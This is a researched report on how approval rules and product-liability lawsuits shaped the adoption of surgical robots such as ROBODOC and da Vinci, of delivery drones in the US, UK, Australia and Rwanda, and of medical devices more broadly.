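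### What stopped the robot

German hospitals stopped using ROBODOC without an order from a regulator or judge. In January 2003 the magazine *Der Spiegel* published an article in which patients described themselves as cripples and all but one of the specialists quoted opposed the method. Götz founded a patients' group the same month. A year later no German hospital was using the robot. Caetano da Rosa attributes this to the press, together with the patients' campaign and the lawsuits, which hospitals could read about even if they weren't losing them.

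But the business was already in trouble. ROBODOC's maker had 120 employees in 2000, by her count, and 54 in May 2001, according to its annual report. The company behind CASPAR stopped operating that month. Hospitals may have been losing interest in expensive robots with no proven benefit well before the scandal, and the publicity then ended what interest remained.

### Whether the German operations improved the device

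German surgeons helped to develop the robot. The original version required a separate operation to put the pins in. A later version matched the scan to the surface of the bone instead, and surgeons had used it in about half of the 10,000 operations worldwide by the end of 2000. The FDA did not allow an American trial of that version until April 2000. Surgeons in Frankfurt also did the first 100 knee replacements with the robot, and *A Perspective on Robotic Assistance for Knee Arthroplasty* reports that they cut the operating time from 130 minutes to between 90 and 100.

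These were improvements in convenience and speed. The German operations produced very little evidence on whether patients did better than they would have with surgery by hand. Honl's trial assigned 74 people to the robot, less than 1% of the Germans who had the robotic operation. If the hospitals had randomised even one patient in ten from the start, they would have had about a thousand to compare by 2004, and they would probably have noticed a difference as large as Honl's within the first few years.

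The FDA cleared the pinless robot for hip surgery in August 2008, 14 years after surgeons in Frankfurt began using the original. Integrated Surgical Systems' *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness* (2008), the document behind the decision, relies on two American trials and on tests with cadavers and greyhounds, and doesn't mention the German operations. Curexo owned the robot by then, and BioSpace's *DigiMatch(TM)n ROBODOC® Surgical System Receives U.S. FDA 510(k) Marketing Clearance* called it the first robot of its kind cleared for orthopaedic surgery.

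Americans lost little by waiting for ROBODOC. Kalra and Groves found that delay leads to more deaths when a machine is already safer than what people use, but ROBODOC performed only as well as surgeons working by hand in the trials that finally got it cleared. German patients bore most of the risk in the meantime, and German hospitals paid for the machines. Some of those patients had asked for ROBODOC by name, and the Frankfurt hospital had assured them on its website that the robot caused no complications of its own.

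## Delivery drones: waiting for permission and flying elsewhere

In March 2015, after a wait of more than half a year, the FAA let Amazon test a delivery drone outdoors in the United States. By then Amazon had stopped using that model. In Senate testimony five days later, Misener (2015), the company's vice president for public policy, called the drone "obsolete" and said Amazon was already flying better ones abroad. The delay came from the need for prior approval and had little to do with fear of lawsuits. Drones help separate the effects of permits from those of liability, which are often mixed together in the history of driverless cars.

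### Why flying out of sight took special permission

Pilots must watch for other aircraft and avoid them. A drone's operator has to do this from the ground, and can't if the drone is out of sight or the radio link fails. A delivery several miles away therefore broke a basic rule of flying unless the FAA made an exception, and the agency judged each request by its aircraft, route and precautions.

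The first general rule for small commercial drones took effect in August 2016. It let businesses fly drones weighing less than 55 pounds without asking each time, as long as the operator could see the drone. The FAA could waive the line-of-sight condition for some work, such as inspecting pipelines, but not for a company paid to carry other people's goods. Such a company needed an air carrier certificate, under rules written for charter planes. Wing, a drone company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, got the first in April 2019. UPS got one that September and Amazon in August 2020. Zipline, a California company that had been flying in Africa since 2016, got the fourth in June 2022, according to Aviation Week's *Zipline Wins FAA Part 135 Ticket For Drone Deliveries*.

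Even with a certificate, the company still needed exemptions from rules that assume a crew, such as one requiring certain papers on board, and FAA approval of the aircraft itself. Wing's application for approval of its Hummingbird drone ran past the three-year limit, and the FAA (2024) had to extend it before publishing the criteria the drone would have to meet. Each new delivery area also needed an environmental review. Wing's chief executive, Woodworth (2024), told Congress that this review was the slowest part of expanding. He had earlier asked for a system that let Wing fly "by rule rather than by exception".

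The rule the FAA proposed in August 2025 would do much of that. Manufacturers would declare that their drones met accepted standards, and operators would get permission for a type of work instead of arguing for each flight path. But the agency missed its 7 December 2026 deadline for the final rule (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The final version had been with the White House's regulatory reviewers since 10 July.

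Part of the delay comes from a disagreement about safety. Under the proposal, a drone would sometimes have the right of way over a piloted aircraft that wasn't broadcasting its position. AOPA, which represents private pilots, wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whatever equipment it carries. The FAA reopened public comments on this point in January 2026. A quicker rule might have put people in older planes without transmitters at greater risk.

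### What Amazon gained by testing abroad

Amazon released a picture of its delivery drone on 1 December 2013, and its founder, Jeff Bezos, thought customers might be using the service in four or five years. Early in 2014, the company began asking the FAA for permission to test outdoors. Misener testified at a hearing that Amazon never had to wait more than a month or two for permission in other countries. Officials there also approved a whole category of drone, so engineers could change the design without applying again. The FAA approved only a single model, and Amazon had to keep it within sight. After the hearing, the agency approved a newer model within three weeks, which suggests it could have handled the first request faster.

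In 2015 Amazon was testing delivery drones in British Columbia, at a site about 2,000 feet from the American border. In 2016 the British government agreed to let Amazon try flights beyond the operator's sight, and that December the company delivered its first parcel to a customer near Cambridge, 13 minutes after the order. The trial began with two customers. It never became a regular service, and in 2021 Amazon cut much of its British drone team.

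Misener admitted in 2015 that no country where Amazon had warehouses allowed commercial drone deliveries, which weakens the story of American companies fleeing American rules. Going abroad let Amazon run test flights and improve its designs faster, but gave it no market. Misener also did not think regulators anywhere could quickly write rules for flights beyond the operator's sight, but he complained that the FAA had barely started.

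Both companies accepted strict liability to get permission sooner. In Britain, the owner of an aircraft must pay for damage it does on the ground even if nobody was careless, and Australia, where Wing did its early testing, has a similar law. This is what one would expect if permission was hard to get and the expected damages were small.

### How Rwanda approved a drone that nobody had certified

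An aviation authority normally certifies an aircraft by checking it against a list of technical requirements, but in 2015 hardly any such requirements existed for delivery drones. The alternative is to set a level of safety and let the operator show how it will reach that level, given the aircraft, crew, mission and location.

Suppose a falling drone hits anyone within an area of 10 square metres, and 500 people per square kilometre are outdoors under its route. About one crash in 200 would then hit somebody. If the drone crashes once in 10,000 flights, it hits someone once in two million flights. A regulator that wanted no more than one hit in ten million flights could accept a parachute that works four times out of five, a route over a fifth as many people, or a drone that crashes a fifth as often. The operator would choose among these options and have to provide evidence that its choice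 meets the limit.

Zipline began drone deliveries in Rwanda in October 2016, before the country introduced its performance-based rule for all drones in January 2018, though Rwanda is often credited with starting drone delivery under such a rule. The World Economic Forum's *Advanced Drone Operations Toolkit* (2018) describes the sequence in detail, but the Forum helped to write the rule and had an interest in the rule's reputation. Zipline began talking to the health ministry in early 2015. Rwanda's existing drone rules were prescriptive and didn't fit, so the government authorised Zipline to fly as a state aircraft, for emergency deliveries only.

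Under the earlier arrangement, Zipline still had to demonstrate that its system worked. Getting from the first idea to the first flights took about 18 months, including a year of work with the civil aviation authority. Zipline gave air traffic controllers a simple system for tracking its drones. In one test flight, with observers posted along a 10-kilometre route, a drone had to hold an assigned altitude and keep to its path. In another, the drone had to circle for an hour and still deliver blood that was cold enough to use. Inspectors reviewed the training of the staff who supervised the flights, because they couldn't take over and steer the drone themselves.

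Zipline's argument about midair collisions was simpler. It argued that Rwanda had so little air traffic that a collision would be very unlikely even if its drones couldn't detect other aircraft. It couldn't make the same argument about hitting people on the ground, because Rwanda is more densely populated than New Jersey.

The new rule was meant to let the service grow, but at first it slowed Zipline down. The company was expanding from 21 delivery points to 473, and its chief operating officer expected the risk reviews for the new routes to take five years. Even a flexible rule can require a lot of paperwork if officials must examine every route.

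A flexible standard can also be less certain than a rigid one. Swiss Post, which started testing medical deliveries with the American company Matternet in 2015, found that the requirements for flying over towns were "a moving target". At first the Swiss authority wouldn't let the drones fly even over cows, and it asked for so many changes that Swiss Post looked for another manufacturer. Matternet kept changing its aircraft and training until the authority was satisfied. Here an uncertain standard did lead to more safety engineering. It helped that the officials explained their concerns, whereas a jury does so only after an accident, if at all.

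### Shorter waits and less wasted blood

Nisingizwe and colleagues studied the Rwandan flights in a 2022 paper, using records from 20 health facilities between 2015 and 2019. From March 2017, drones delivered 12,733 orders of blood products to these facilities, and 43% were emergencies. An emergency delivery took 50 minutes on average, including packing. That was 79 minutes faster than the blood service's estimates for the same trips by road, and 98 minutes faster than Google Maps' estimates. The time saved ranged from 3 minutes to three and a half hours, depending on the distance and the roads.

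To measure waste, the study compared the monthly number of expired blood units before and after drone deliveries began, allowing for the existing trend. Facilities threw away about seven fewer units a month in total, a 67% reduction after a year. Hospitals that can get blood within the hour don't need to stock rare types just in case.

The road times were estimates rather than timed journeys. *Facilitators and barriers to blood and blood product accessibility and use*, a review of African studies, gives the median estimate as two hours. The analysis of waste had no comparison group of hospitals without drones, so some other improvement in the blood service could explain part of the drop. The study also did not measure whether patients lived longer or whether the service was worth its cost.

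*Last-Mile Delivery in Healthcare*, a study by researchers at the Wharton business school, compares changes at Rwandan hospitals that had just begun receiving drone deliveries with changes at hospitals still waiting for them. With deliveries, all the hospitals kept less blood in stock and wasted less. Deaths in hospital from bleeding after childbirth and from serious injuries also fell sharply, but mainly at hospitals near the drone base. Those hospitals also gave more transfusions, especially of platelets and plasma, which they couldn't store themselves. This makes it more believable that the drones saved lives, because a nationwide improvement in maternity care should have helped distant hospitals as well.

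### Whether African flights counted in America

Zipline first flew long-distance deliveries in the United States during the pandemic, 43 months after its first deliveries in Rwanda. IEEE Spectrum's *Zipline Launches Long-Distance Drone Delivery of COVID-19 Supplies in the U.S* describes an emergency waiver that let the company carry masks and gowns between two medical sites in North Carolina, about 17 kilometres apart. The same trip took just over 20 minutes by road, so the delay had made little difference to Americans on that route.

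In 2023 Zipline got permission to deliver commercially beyond visual line of sight in Utah and Arkansas. By then it had made 750,000 deliveries without a major safety incident, according to FreightWaves' *Zipline secures key operational approval for drone package deliveries*. But the FAA's letter, quoted in Inside Unmanned Systems' *FAA Authorizes Zipline for BVLOS Flights*, based the approval on the request's similarity to exemptions already granted to UPS and Matternet, not on that record. The airline pilots' union and an association of crop-dusting pilots opposed the exemption because they hadn't seen enough data.

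That objection makes some sense. Hundreds of thousands of flights in Rwanda and Ghana are good evidence that an aircraft can stay in the air, but poor evidence that it can avoid a low-flying crop duster in Arkansas, because Zipline had won approval in Rwanda partly by showing that there was almost nothing to avoid. The experience surely improved Zipline's aircraft and its application, and a Zipline manager wrote in The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, that the FAA had asked the company to chair a rulemaking effort on flights beyond the operator's sight. But the experience didn't replace the American process. In May 2026, Zipline (2026) was still asking regulators to recognise data from other countries and to stop making operators start again with each new deployment.

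Regulators may have made more use of foreign approval methods than of foreign flight records. Tanzania used Rwanda's rule as a model. The World Economic Forum also reports that the risk assessment developed in Switzerland helped Matternet expand into the United States, where it began carrying laboratory samples for a North Carolina hospital group in 2019.

### What has crashed

Zipline told an aviation conference in May 2026 that it had made more than 2.3 million deliveries and flown 130 million miles without injuring anyone. If the company's own figures are right, its true injury rate is unlikely to be above one in about 770,000 flights, or one in 43 million miles. Waymo's cars are in an injury crash every one to two million miles, but they carry passengers and drive among other people's cars. An injury count also leaves out drones that came down without hitting anybody, and Zipline's aircraft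 carry parachutes to help them do that.

Swiss officials tested a drone parachute themselves because no standard existed to check it against, but a test shows safety only under the conditions it covers. In January 2019 a Swiss Post drone came down in Lake Zurich. In May another fell into a wood in Zurich, close to a group of small children, after the line to its parachute broke. Nobody was hurt, and Swiss Post suspended the flights.

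Wing's most disruptive accident was probably in September 2022, when one of its drones landed on a power line in Logan, Queensland, and about 2,000 customers lost electricity.

Amazon has had more trouble. Its drones crashed five times in four months in 2021 at its test site in Pendleton, Oregon. The list below starts with the worst of those crashes, followed by some of Amazon's later accidents.

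| Date | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Pendleton test site | A motor failed, and the crash started a fire that burned about 25 acres |
| December 2024 | Pendleton test site | Two drones shut off their motors in the air during light rain, because their sensors wrongly indicated that they had landed |
| October 2025 | Tolleson, Arizona | Two drones on deliveries hit the same crane |
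| November 2025 | Waco, Texas | A drone cut an internet cable after a delivery |
| February 2026 | Richardson, Texas | A drone hit an apartment building |

Amazon stopped deliveries for about two months from January 2025. It attributed the pause to a separate problem, that dust could distort the drones' altitude readings, and changed the software. After the crane collisions, it resumed flights within days. None of these accidents seriously injured anyone, but the last three happened where people live and work, and the FAA had already allowed the aircraft to fly there. Calculating a crash rate from this list would require the number of flights. Amazon's drones are also much heavier than Wing's, so each fall could do more harm.

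### Delays that the FAA didn't cause

The FAA regulated Wing and Amazon under the same rules. Wing began a regular service in Christiansburg, Virginia, in October 2019, six months after receiving its certificate. Amazon made its first American customer deliveries in December 2022, 28 months after its own certificate and 38 months after Wing's start. Amazon's crashes in Pendleton can explain a good deal of that gap more easily than the shared rules can, though crashes and regulatory delay are connected, because a drone that keeps crashing also takes longer to get approved.

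Comparing Wing's progress in Australia and America gives a rough idea of how much the FAA delayed it. Australia allowed Wing to run a regular service in Canberra in April 2019, only six months before Wing started one in Virginia. The gap then widened, because Wing grew quickly in the suburbs of Logan, while in America it needed new approvals for each expansion and, for years, people on the ground to watch the sky. In late 2024, Woodworth was still describing Australia as a place where regulation "allows for scaled operations". American rules seem to have delayed the growth of large services much more than the launch of the first ones.

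The conditions on Amazon's 2022 approval also held back its early service by restricting flights over roads and people, which ruled out most homes. By May 2023 Amazon had made about 100 deliveries, against a target of 10,000 for the year. But it had also laid off much of the team that January, and a leaked internal projection put the cost of a drone delivery in 2025 at about $63, too much for cheap household items whatever the permit allowed.

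Neighbours also caused delay. People in the Canberra suburb of Bonython organised against the noise of Wing's trial in 2018, and Wing developed a quieter drone. In College Station, Texas, the mayor wrote to the FAA in 2024 to oppose Amazon's plan to increase its flights from 200 to 469 a day. Woodworth reported that more than 95% of the feedback Wing collected around Dallas was positive, but much of it came from the company's own events, which people who hate the sound of drones may not attend.

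By August 2026, when Amazon announced its expansion to nearly 500 cities, individual approvals were evidently no longer stopping a company of its size. They probably still burden small operators more, because those operators must spread the cost of lawyers and reviews over far fewer flights. Even the new rule won't remove the other obstacles, and industry officials quoted in Aviation Week's *BVLOS Rule Will Be Starting Point, Not Finish Line* expect it to only start the move to commercial scale.

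### Who took the risk and who got the benefit

Amazon's foreign tests shifted a small risk to people near Cambridge, who had drones flying overhead so that an American company could improve a product most of them never got to use. The harm was slight because the flights were few and largely over farmland, but the local benefit was slight too. Wing's service in Australia did benefit local customers, who had coffee delivered, but it also exposed neighbours who ordered nothing to the noise.

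Zipline's case is different because its service probably wouldn't have started in America even under looser rules. Its drones are most useful where blood is scarce, hospitals are scattered and roads are slow. Rwanda had all three problems, and its health ministry wanted the service enough to argue for it with the aviation authority. Rwandans did take on the risk of a new kind of aircraft before Americans did, as German patients had with ROBODOC. But Rwanda had a need that the drones met, and researchers later measured the benefit.

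Michigan Public's *They're a world leader in using drones for healthcare* (2026) describes Noella Mukanoheli, who was nine months pregnant and bleeding heavily in April 2026. Her local clinic had no doctor, and reaching one took three hours by motorbike and then ambulance. The hospital in Muhanga had no blood of her type. Two drones brought some within minutes, and she and the baby survived. Two months later she didn't have enough to eat and couldn't breastfeed, and the baby was malnourished. The United States had promised Zipline $150 million to expand in Rwanda and four other African countries, while cutting about $200 million from aid groups that provided food and health care in rural Rwanda.

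## What lawsuits did to medical devices and surgical robots

American medical device makers must file an FDA application for most new products that carry a real risk, and the federal courts publish a list of the largest groups of lawsuits against them. Economists can therefore count how many products a firm tried to launch before, during and after a lawsuit, which is much harder for cars or drones.

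Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, studied lawsuits against 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020. They looked at suits that a panel of federal judges had sent to a single court because many patients were suing over the same device. They found 37 of these consolidated lawsuits, which comprised 215,483 individual cases and targeted 16 of the firms. The suits involved only 28 of the 2,089 categories of devices that the firms sold.

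Galasso and Luo compared each firm's applications in a category during years with a lawsuit to its applications in years without one. They controlled for changes that affected every firm in a given year and for the number of reported injuries and malfunctions. In categories that faced a lawsuit at some point, a firm had a 37% chance of filing at least one application in a year without a lawsuit. During the lawsuit, the chance was about 40% lower. These lawsuits typically last seven years, so a firm that would have filed in two or three of those years filed in one or two.

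| Who and when | Change in the yearly chance of filing an application |
|---|---|
| Sued firm, in the category of the lawsuit | 16 points lower |
| Other firms, in the same category | 6 points lower |
| Sued firm, in closely related categories | No clear change |
| Sued firm, further away in the same medical specialty | 5 points higher |
| Sued firm, first year after the lawsuit | 12 points lower |
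| Sued firm, from the second year after the lawsuit | No clear change |

Galasso and Luo describe the rivals' fall as half that of the sued firms, but by their own estimates it was little more than a third. The sued firms' patenting didn't slow and may have increased, so they apparently kept inventing but held back the products.

Something else could have caused both the lawsuits and the fall in applications. Bad publicity about a type of implant, for instance, might attract lawyers and drive away customers. Galasso and Luo found no fall before the lawsuits began, and allowing for product recalls made little difference. When they compared only very similar technologies within the same firm and year, the fall shrank to about 10 points and the evidence for it weakened. They therefore looked for events that made lawsuits more or less likely for reasons unrelated to a firm's plans.

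### Injury reports that lawyers couldn't find

The FDA collects reports of injuries, deaths and malfunctions and puts them in a database that anyone can search. Lawyers search it to find devices worth suing over. In the late 1990s, thousands of reports were arriving every month and the agency had about 15 people to read them. So it let the makers of some devices send quarterly summaries instead, which went into a second database that it didn't publish. Between 1999 and 2019, that database took in 5.8 million reports. When Kaiser Health News revealed it in 2019, a former head of the FDA said he hadn't known about it.

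Hidden reporting gave Galasso and Luo something close to an experiment. If two equally dangerous devices each injure 200 patients a year, but half the reports on one go into the hidden database, a lawyer searching the public records will think the other is twice as dangerous. In the data, public reports made a lawsuit more likely and hidden ones made no difference. Firms launched more products where hidden reporting had made a lawsuit less likely.

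The result supports the direction of the effect but is little help in estimating its size. The estimates imply that a lawsuit reduces the chance of filing by 109 to 353 percentage points, and a probability can't fall by more than 100. The result may also have another explanation, because doctors couldn't see the hidden reports either and may have kept buying the device. Those sales would have given its maker a reason to launch new versions whether or not anyone sued.

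### A ruling that blocked some lawsuits

In 1996 a balloon catheter burst inside Charles Riegel's coronary artery after his doctor inflated it beyond the pressure limit on its label. Riegel and his wife sued Medtronic, the manufacturer, under New York law. The US Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* in February 2008 that federal law preempted their claims because the catheter had gone through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. The Court noted that the agency spends an average of 1,200 hours on each review.

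Most devices reach the market by an easier route called 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *Riegel* gave these devices no protection. Galasso and Luo compared devices that had premarket approval with high-risk devices that had only 510(k) clearance. After 2008, the approved devices' yearly chance of being in a lawsuit fell by about 3 percentage points relative to the others.

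The remaining lawsuits over approved devices also stopped holding back new products. Before the ruling, a lawsuit reduced the yearly chance of a new application for such a device by 12 percentage points, but afterwards it had no visible effect. This is probably because patients could still sue over manufacturing faults, and a firm fighting a claim about a badly made batch has little reason to delay a new design.

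Preemption therefore seems to have removed a cause of delay. Galasso and Luo didn't test whether the protected devices became more dangerous, so we can't tell from their study whether patients were better off.

### Waiting for the lawsuit to end

The fall in applications was at least as large in the eighth year of a lawsuit as in the first, and even firms with short lawsuits didn't recover until those lawsuits ended. The time it takes to develop a safer device therefore doesn't seem enough to explain the gap. If it were, applications should have started to recover once the new design was ready, even if the lawsuit was still going on.

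Firms seem to have been waiting, partly because a redesign can look like an admission that the original product was defective. Suppose a hip implant sheds metal particles, and during a lawsuit its maker works out how to prevent this. Launching the better implant would protect new patients, but it might help existing ones argue that the old implant was defective. Federal courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a later redesign to prove a defect, though they may admit it for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible when the maker denies it. State rules vary, and lawyers advise firms to think carefully before redesigning a product during a lawsuit. People in the industry told Galasso and Luo that firms did have this worry.

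*Overview and Perspectives* (Jones and Hunziker, 1994) reports that car engineers felt constrained about even discussing safety improvements, because a court might treat a change as proof that the earlier design was deficient. This seriously weakens the argument that lawsuits make machines safer. The maker has the strongest reason to fix its product in the long run, but it also has a reason to leave the product unchanged during the seven years when people are most worried about it.

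Nobody was suing the rivals, so fear of helping the plaintiffs can't easily explain why they slowed down too. They may have been waiting to learn what the courts and the FDA would demand of that kind of device, which would make this one of the few cases where legal uncertainty itself delayed products. Or they may have lost customers who no longer trusted the whole category. Galasso and Luo can't separate the two explanations. Among the sued firms, the slowdown was roughly the same whether they won, lost or settled, though only a few cases ended in a clear win or loss. That suggests having a lawsuit open mattered more than having to pay at the end, and a time limit on these proceedings might reduce the delay without reducing anyone's compensation.

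### Were the later devices safer?

The lawsuits probably made devices safer, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the delay. Nobody had figures for how many patients used each device, so Galasso and Luo measured the share of reports about a device that involved an injury or death. This share was 21 percentage points lower for devices that the sued firms introduced during a lawsuit than for those they had introduced before it, and 47 points lower for devices they introduced afterwards.

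The second figure is hard to take at face value. Only about 36% of all reports in the public database involve an injury or death, so the litigated devices must have started far above the average. The share of serious reports can also fall without anyone being safer. If a device draws 300 reports of injury and 700 of malfunction, 30% are serious. If more alert hospitals then report another 500 minor malfunctions, the share drops to 20% even though the number of injuries is unchanged. The total number of serious reports also fell, which is some evidence of improved safety, but lower sales of the devices may also explain the drop.

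Galasso and Luo also looked at patents, counting one as related to safety if its title or summary used words such as "safe", "failure" or "error". About 6.6% of the firms' device patents qualified. During a lawsuit, the share rose by 1.7 percentage points in the technologies involved, then returned to normal afterwards. Lawyers could have suggested the wording, but together with the injury reports, the increase is reasonable evidence that lawsuits pushed research towards safety while delaying the products that would have used it.

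### What executives said

Earlier evidence came largely from surveys. *The impact of product liability* (McGuire, 1988) surveyed 500 chief executives for the Conference Board, an American business research group. According to the Mackinac Center, which campaigns for free markets, four in ten said product liability had a major impact on their company, and a third of the firms had cancelled a new product because of it. One chairman called the system a "lottery with no consistency".

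A year earlier, the same organisation had surveyed companies' risk managers, who reported hardly any effect on revenue or market share but said their products had become safer and their labels clearer. Both groups may have been right about what they saw, since risk managers deal with insurance and executives decide what to launch. But executives were also pressing Congress to limit lawsuits at the time, and we can't tell from the surveys whether the cancelled products were dangerous.

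### Firms that spent more on research

In a 1993 study of large American manufacturers in the 1980s, the economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that liability went with more research. At average liability costs, firms spent about 15% more on research and development, relative to sales, than they would have without liability. The relationship turned negative only when liability costs were very high.

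The National Academy of Engineering's *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) reports that Piper Aircraft paid a $30 million premium in 1987 for insurance with a $25 million deductible. The company went bankrupt four years later.

Viscusi and Moore compared different firms at one time, so the cause may run the other way, with inventive firms attracting more lawsuits. Viscusi later became more sceptical, writing in an article for the Cato Institute that industries with rapid technical change had higher liability costs relative to sales, which he offered as evidence that courts were biased against unfamiliar products. He also cited a study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, who found that limits on lawsuits in some states were associated with 24,000 fewer accidental deaths outside traffic between 1981 and 2000. This is weak evidence about any particular machine, because the figure covers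 everything from falls to poisoning and states that change their injury laws may differ in other ways.

### Doctors who feared being sued

*Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) studied states that had limited the liability of doctors and hospitals, many by capping damages for pain and suffering. Patenting of medical instruments was roughly 14% lower where a cap was in force, according to a Cato Institute summary. If fear of lawsuits discouraged invention, patenting should have risen in those states.

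Doctors who worry about malpractice claims will pay for equipment that prevents mistakes. When they worry less, demand for it falls, and inventors work on something else. The effect was strongest in the medical fields where patients sue most often, as this explanation predicts. Limiting liability didn't seem to affect the number of very good or very bad inventions, so the lost patents were mostly for inventions of middling quality.

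### A supplier that walked away

Liability had the opposite effect on implants in the 1990s. Vitek made artificial jaw joints using a polymer from DuPont. The joints failed, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had plenty of money. Makers of silicone for breast implants faced similar lawsuits. Implants were a tiny market for these suppliers, since some devices used only a few cents' worth of their material, and DuPont decided to stop selling to implant makers unless it was involved in the design.

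*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019; final version 2022) examined other implants, such as heart valves and pacemakers, leaving out jaw and breast implants, where the problems had started. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to patents for other medical devices. American implant firms also fell behind foreign ones, which could buy polymers elsewhere. The suppliers' own patenting didn't change. Galasso and Luo estimated the loss from the missing devices to be at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting any harm the devices might have done.

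In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability for implants they had no part in designing or making. Implant patenting recovered, but only after four or five years. The law made suppliers' liability both lighter and clearer, so the recovery doesn't show which change they had needed.

### Why the results point in different directions

The results conflict less than they seem to, because those facing liability had different options. A doctor can buy a safer machine, and a manufacturer with moderate liability costs can design one. DuPont could do neither, since it didn't design the implants, and it earned so little from them that leaving the market was the obvious choice. During a lawsuit, a manufacturer can design a safer machine but may be afraid to sell it.

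The studies also measure innovation differently. Viscusi and Moore used research spending, the studies of malpractice and implants used patents, and the 2024 study used both patents and products. In the 2024 study, the number of products fell but the number of patents did not, so a researcher looking only at patents would have concluded that lawsuits did not harm innovation.

The DuPont case may be the most worrying one for robot makers. A company that sells cameras, chips or software to hundreds of industries could decide that selling to a small robotics firm isn't worth the risk, especially if one bad accident would bankrupt the firm and leave the supplier as the only defendant with money. Galasso and Luo mention robotics and artificial intelligence as fields where this could happen.

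Apart from the implant study, hardly any of this research measures uncertainty; it mostly compares more liability with less. The best statistical evidence on uncertainty concerns prior approval rather than liability. Ariel Stern, an economist then at Harvard, found in a 2017 paper that the first high-risk device of a new kind spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in FDA review than the next one of the same kind, or about 28 months instead of 21. She put the cost of the delay at 7% or more of the total cost of bringing such a device to market.

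Stern found that approval times had little to do with how technically novel a device was, so difficulty in understanding the first device of its kind doesn't seem to explain its longer review. Approval times fell after the FDA published guidelines on what evidence it wanted. Part of the drop may have come from the agency's familiarity with a technology by the time it writes guidelines for it. Even so, much of the delay seems to have come from uncertainty about what the FDA would ask for. Small companies were less likely than large ones to be first with a new kind of device, perhaps because they were less able to afford the wait.

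### The da Vinci robot

In July 2000 the FDA cleared Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci, the best-known robot that surgeons steer from a console, for general keyhole surgery through the 510(k) route. The company avoided the full approval process, but as a result *Riegel* wouldn't protect it from lawsuits over the robot's design.

Galasso and Luo (2023), in *Managing Medical Device Liability through Innovation*, counted 253 federal product liability suits related to the company between 2009 and 2022. They think new robots are easier to attack in court than older kinds of device because there is no long-established safety standard to defend them with. It is also hard to tell whether the surgeon, the robot or both caused an injury.

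Many of the claims were about burns. One of the robot's instruments is a pair of scissors that carries an electric current to seal blood vessels, with an insulating cover near the tip. If the insulation fails, the current can burn an organ the surgeon isn't looking at. Intuitive wrote to hospitals in October 2011 about how to use the covers, withdrew one version of them in 2012, and recalled some of the scissors in 2013 because tiny cracks could let current escape. In July 2013 the FDA sent the company a warning letter, partly because Intuitive hadn't told the agency about the 2011 letters.

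Most patients never got to trial. Their lawyers agreed with Intuitive to pause the deadlines for suing while they negotiated, and in 2014 the company set aside about $82 million for settlements. That was around 4% of its revenue that year, which a large company could easily manage. The burns led to design changes, but these came before the settlements and while the FDA was looking into the same instruments, so it is hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed.

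Intuitive also didn't behave like the average firm in the 2024 study. It launched a new model of the whole robot in April 2014, the same month it announced most of the settlement costs. Perhaps it had less to fear because the claims were mainly about a replaceable instrument, a pair of scissors, and a new robot wouldn't be evidence that the old scissors were defective.

### Who should have been warned

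Fred Taylor's case was about training. In September 2008 a surgeon in Bremerton, Washington, removed Taylor's prostate with a da Vinci robot. It was the surgeon's first time using the robot unsupervised by an experienced colleague. Intuitive had advised new users to avoid obese patients, and Taylor was obese. The operation tore his rectum and left him with lasting complications, and he died four years later.

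A jury cleared Intuitive in 2013, but the Washington Supreme Court ordered a new trial in February 2017 in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical*. Intuitive had argued that it had to warn only the surgeon, which is the usual rule for drugs and many devices. The court held that Intuitive also had to warn the hospital, which had bought the robot and decided which surgeons could use it, and that the jury should have been allowed to consider whether Intuitive had given that warning.

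The reasoning makes sense, because a new surgeon may misjudge when he is ready, and the hospital can make him practise first. But the ruling applies only in Washington, and a manufacturer can satisfy it by sending a document, without changing the robot's design. The case may have achieved more through discovery. In 2013 the New York Times reported on company emails from the lawsuit in which sales staff were urged not to let supervision requirements get in the way of more operations. Hospitals that read this had a good reason to set their own training rules instead of relying on the company's.

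### What the injury reports show

In a 2016 paper, Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues reviewed the FDA's 10,624 reports on robotic surgery from 2000 to 2013, including 144 of deaths, 1,391 of injuries and more than 8,000 of malfunctions. In some cases, burnt or broken pieces of an instrument fell into the patient. In others, electricity sparked where it shouldn't have, or an instrument moved when the surgeon didn't intend it to.

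From 2007 onwards there were about 83 reports of injury or death for every 100,000 operations, or one in 1,200, and the rate stayed roughly flat. This is weak evidence that lawsuits were not making the robot much safer, because surgeons were also moving on to more difficult operations and publicity probably encouraged people to report. Many injuries also never reach the database, and some of the deaths would have happened in ordinary surgery too.

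Intuitive's records also show why the share of serious reports is an unreliable measure of safety. In late 2012 the company began reporting many instrument malfunctions that it had previously left out. The number of reports rose sharply and the share that were serious fell, although the instruments had not changed.

A clinical trial did more to change how surgeons operate than any of the lawsuits. In 2018 Pedro Ramirez and colleagues reported on a trial that randomly assigned 631 women with early cervical cancer to open surgery or keyhole surgery, some of it with a robot. After three years, 99% of the open surgery group were alive, compared with 94% of the keyhole group. Many surgeons went back to open operations for this cancer, and in February 2019 the FDA warned that nobody had established the safety of robots for preventing or treating cancer. A woman whose cancer came back could hardly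 have won a lawsuit over this, because nothing in the robot had malfunctioned and nobody could show that open surgery would have cured her.

### Robots that do part of the operation themselves

Most surgical robots still move only as the surgeon directs by hand. In a 2024 review of 49 robots the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023, Audrey Lee and colleagues put 86% in this group. Only 6% had what they call conditional autonomy, in which the robot produces a plan, the surgeon approves it, and the robot carries it out under supervision.

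AquaBeam, which treats an enlarged prostate, is one of the more independent machines. The surgeon marks the tissue to remove on an ultrasound image, and the robot cuts it away with a jet of water. There was nothing equivalent on the market, so the company couldn't use the 510(k) route. The FDA treated it as a new type of device and allowed its sale in December 2017, after a randomised trial with 181 men. Later companies can claim that their devices are equivalent to AquaBeam, which is the advantage Stern found for the second device of a kind. A later version of AquaBeam, cleared in 2024, uses artificial intelligence to help plan which tissue to remove.

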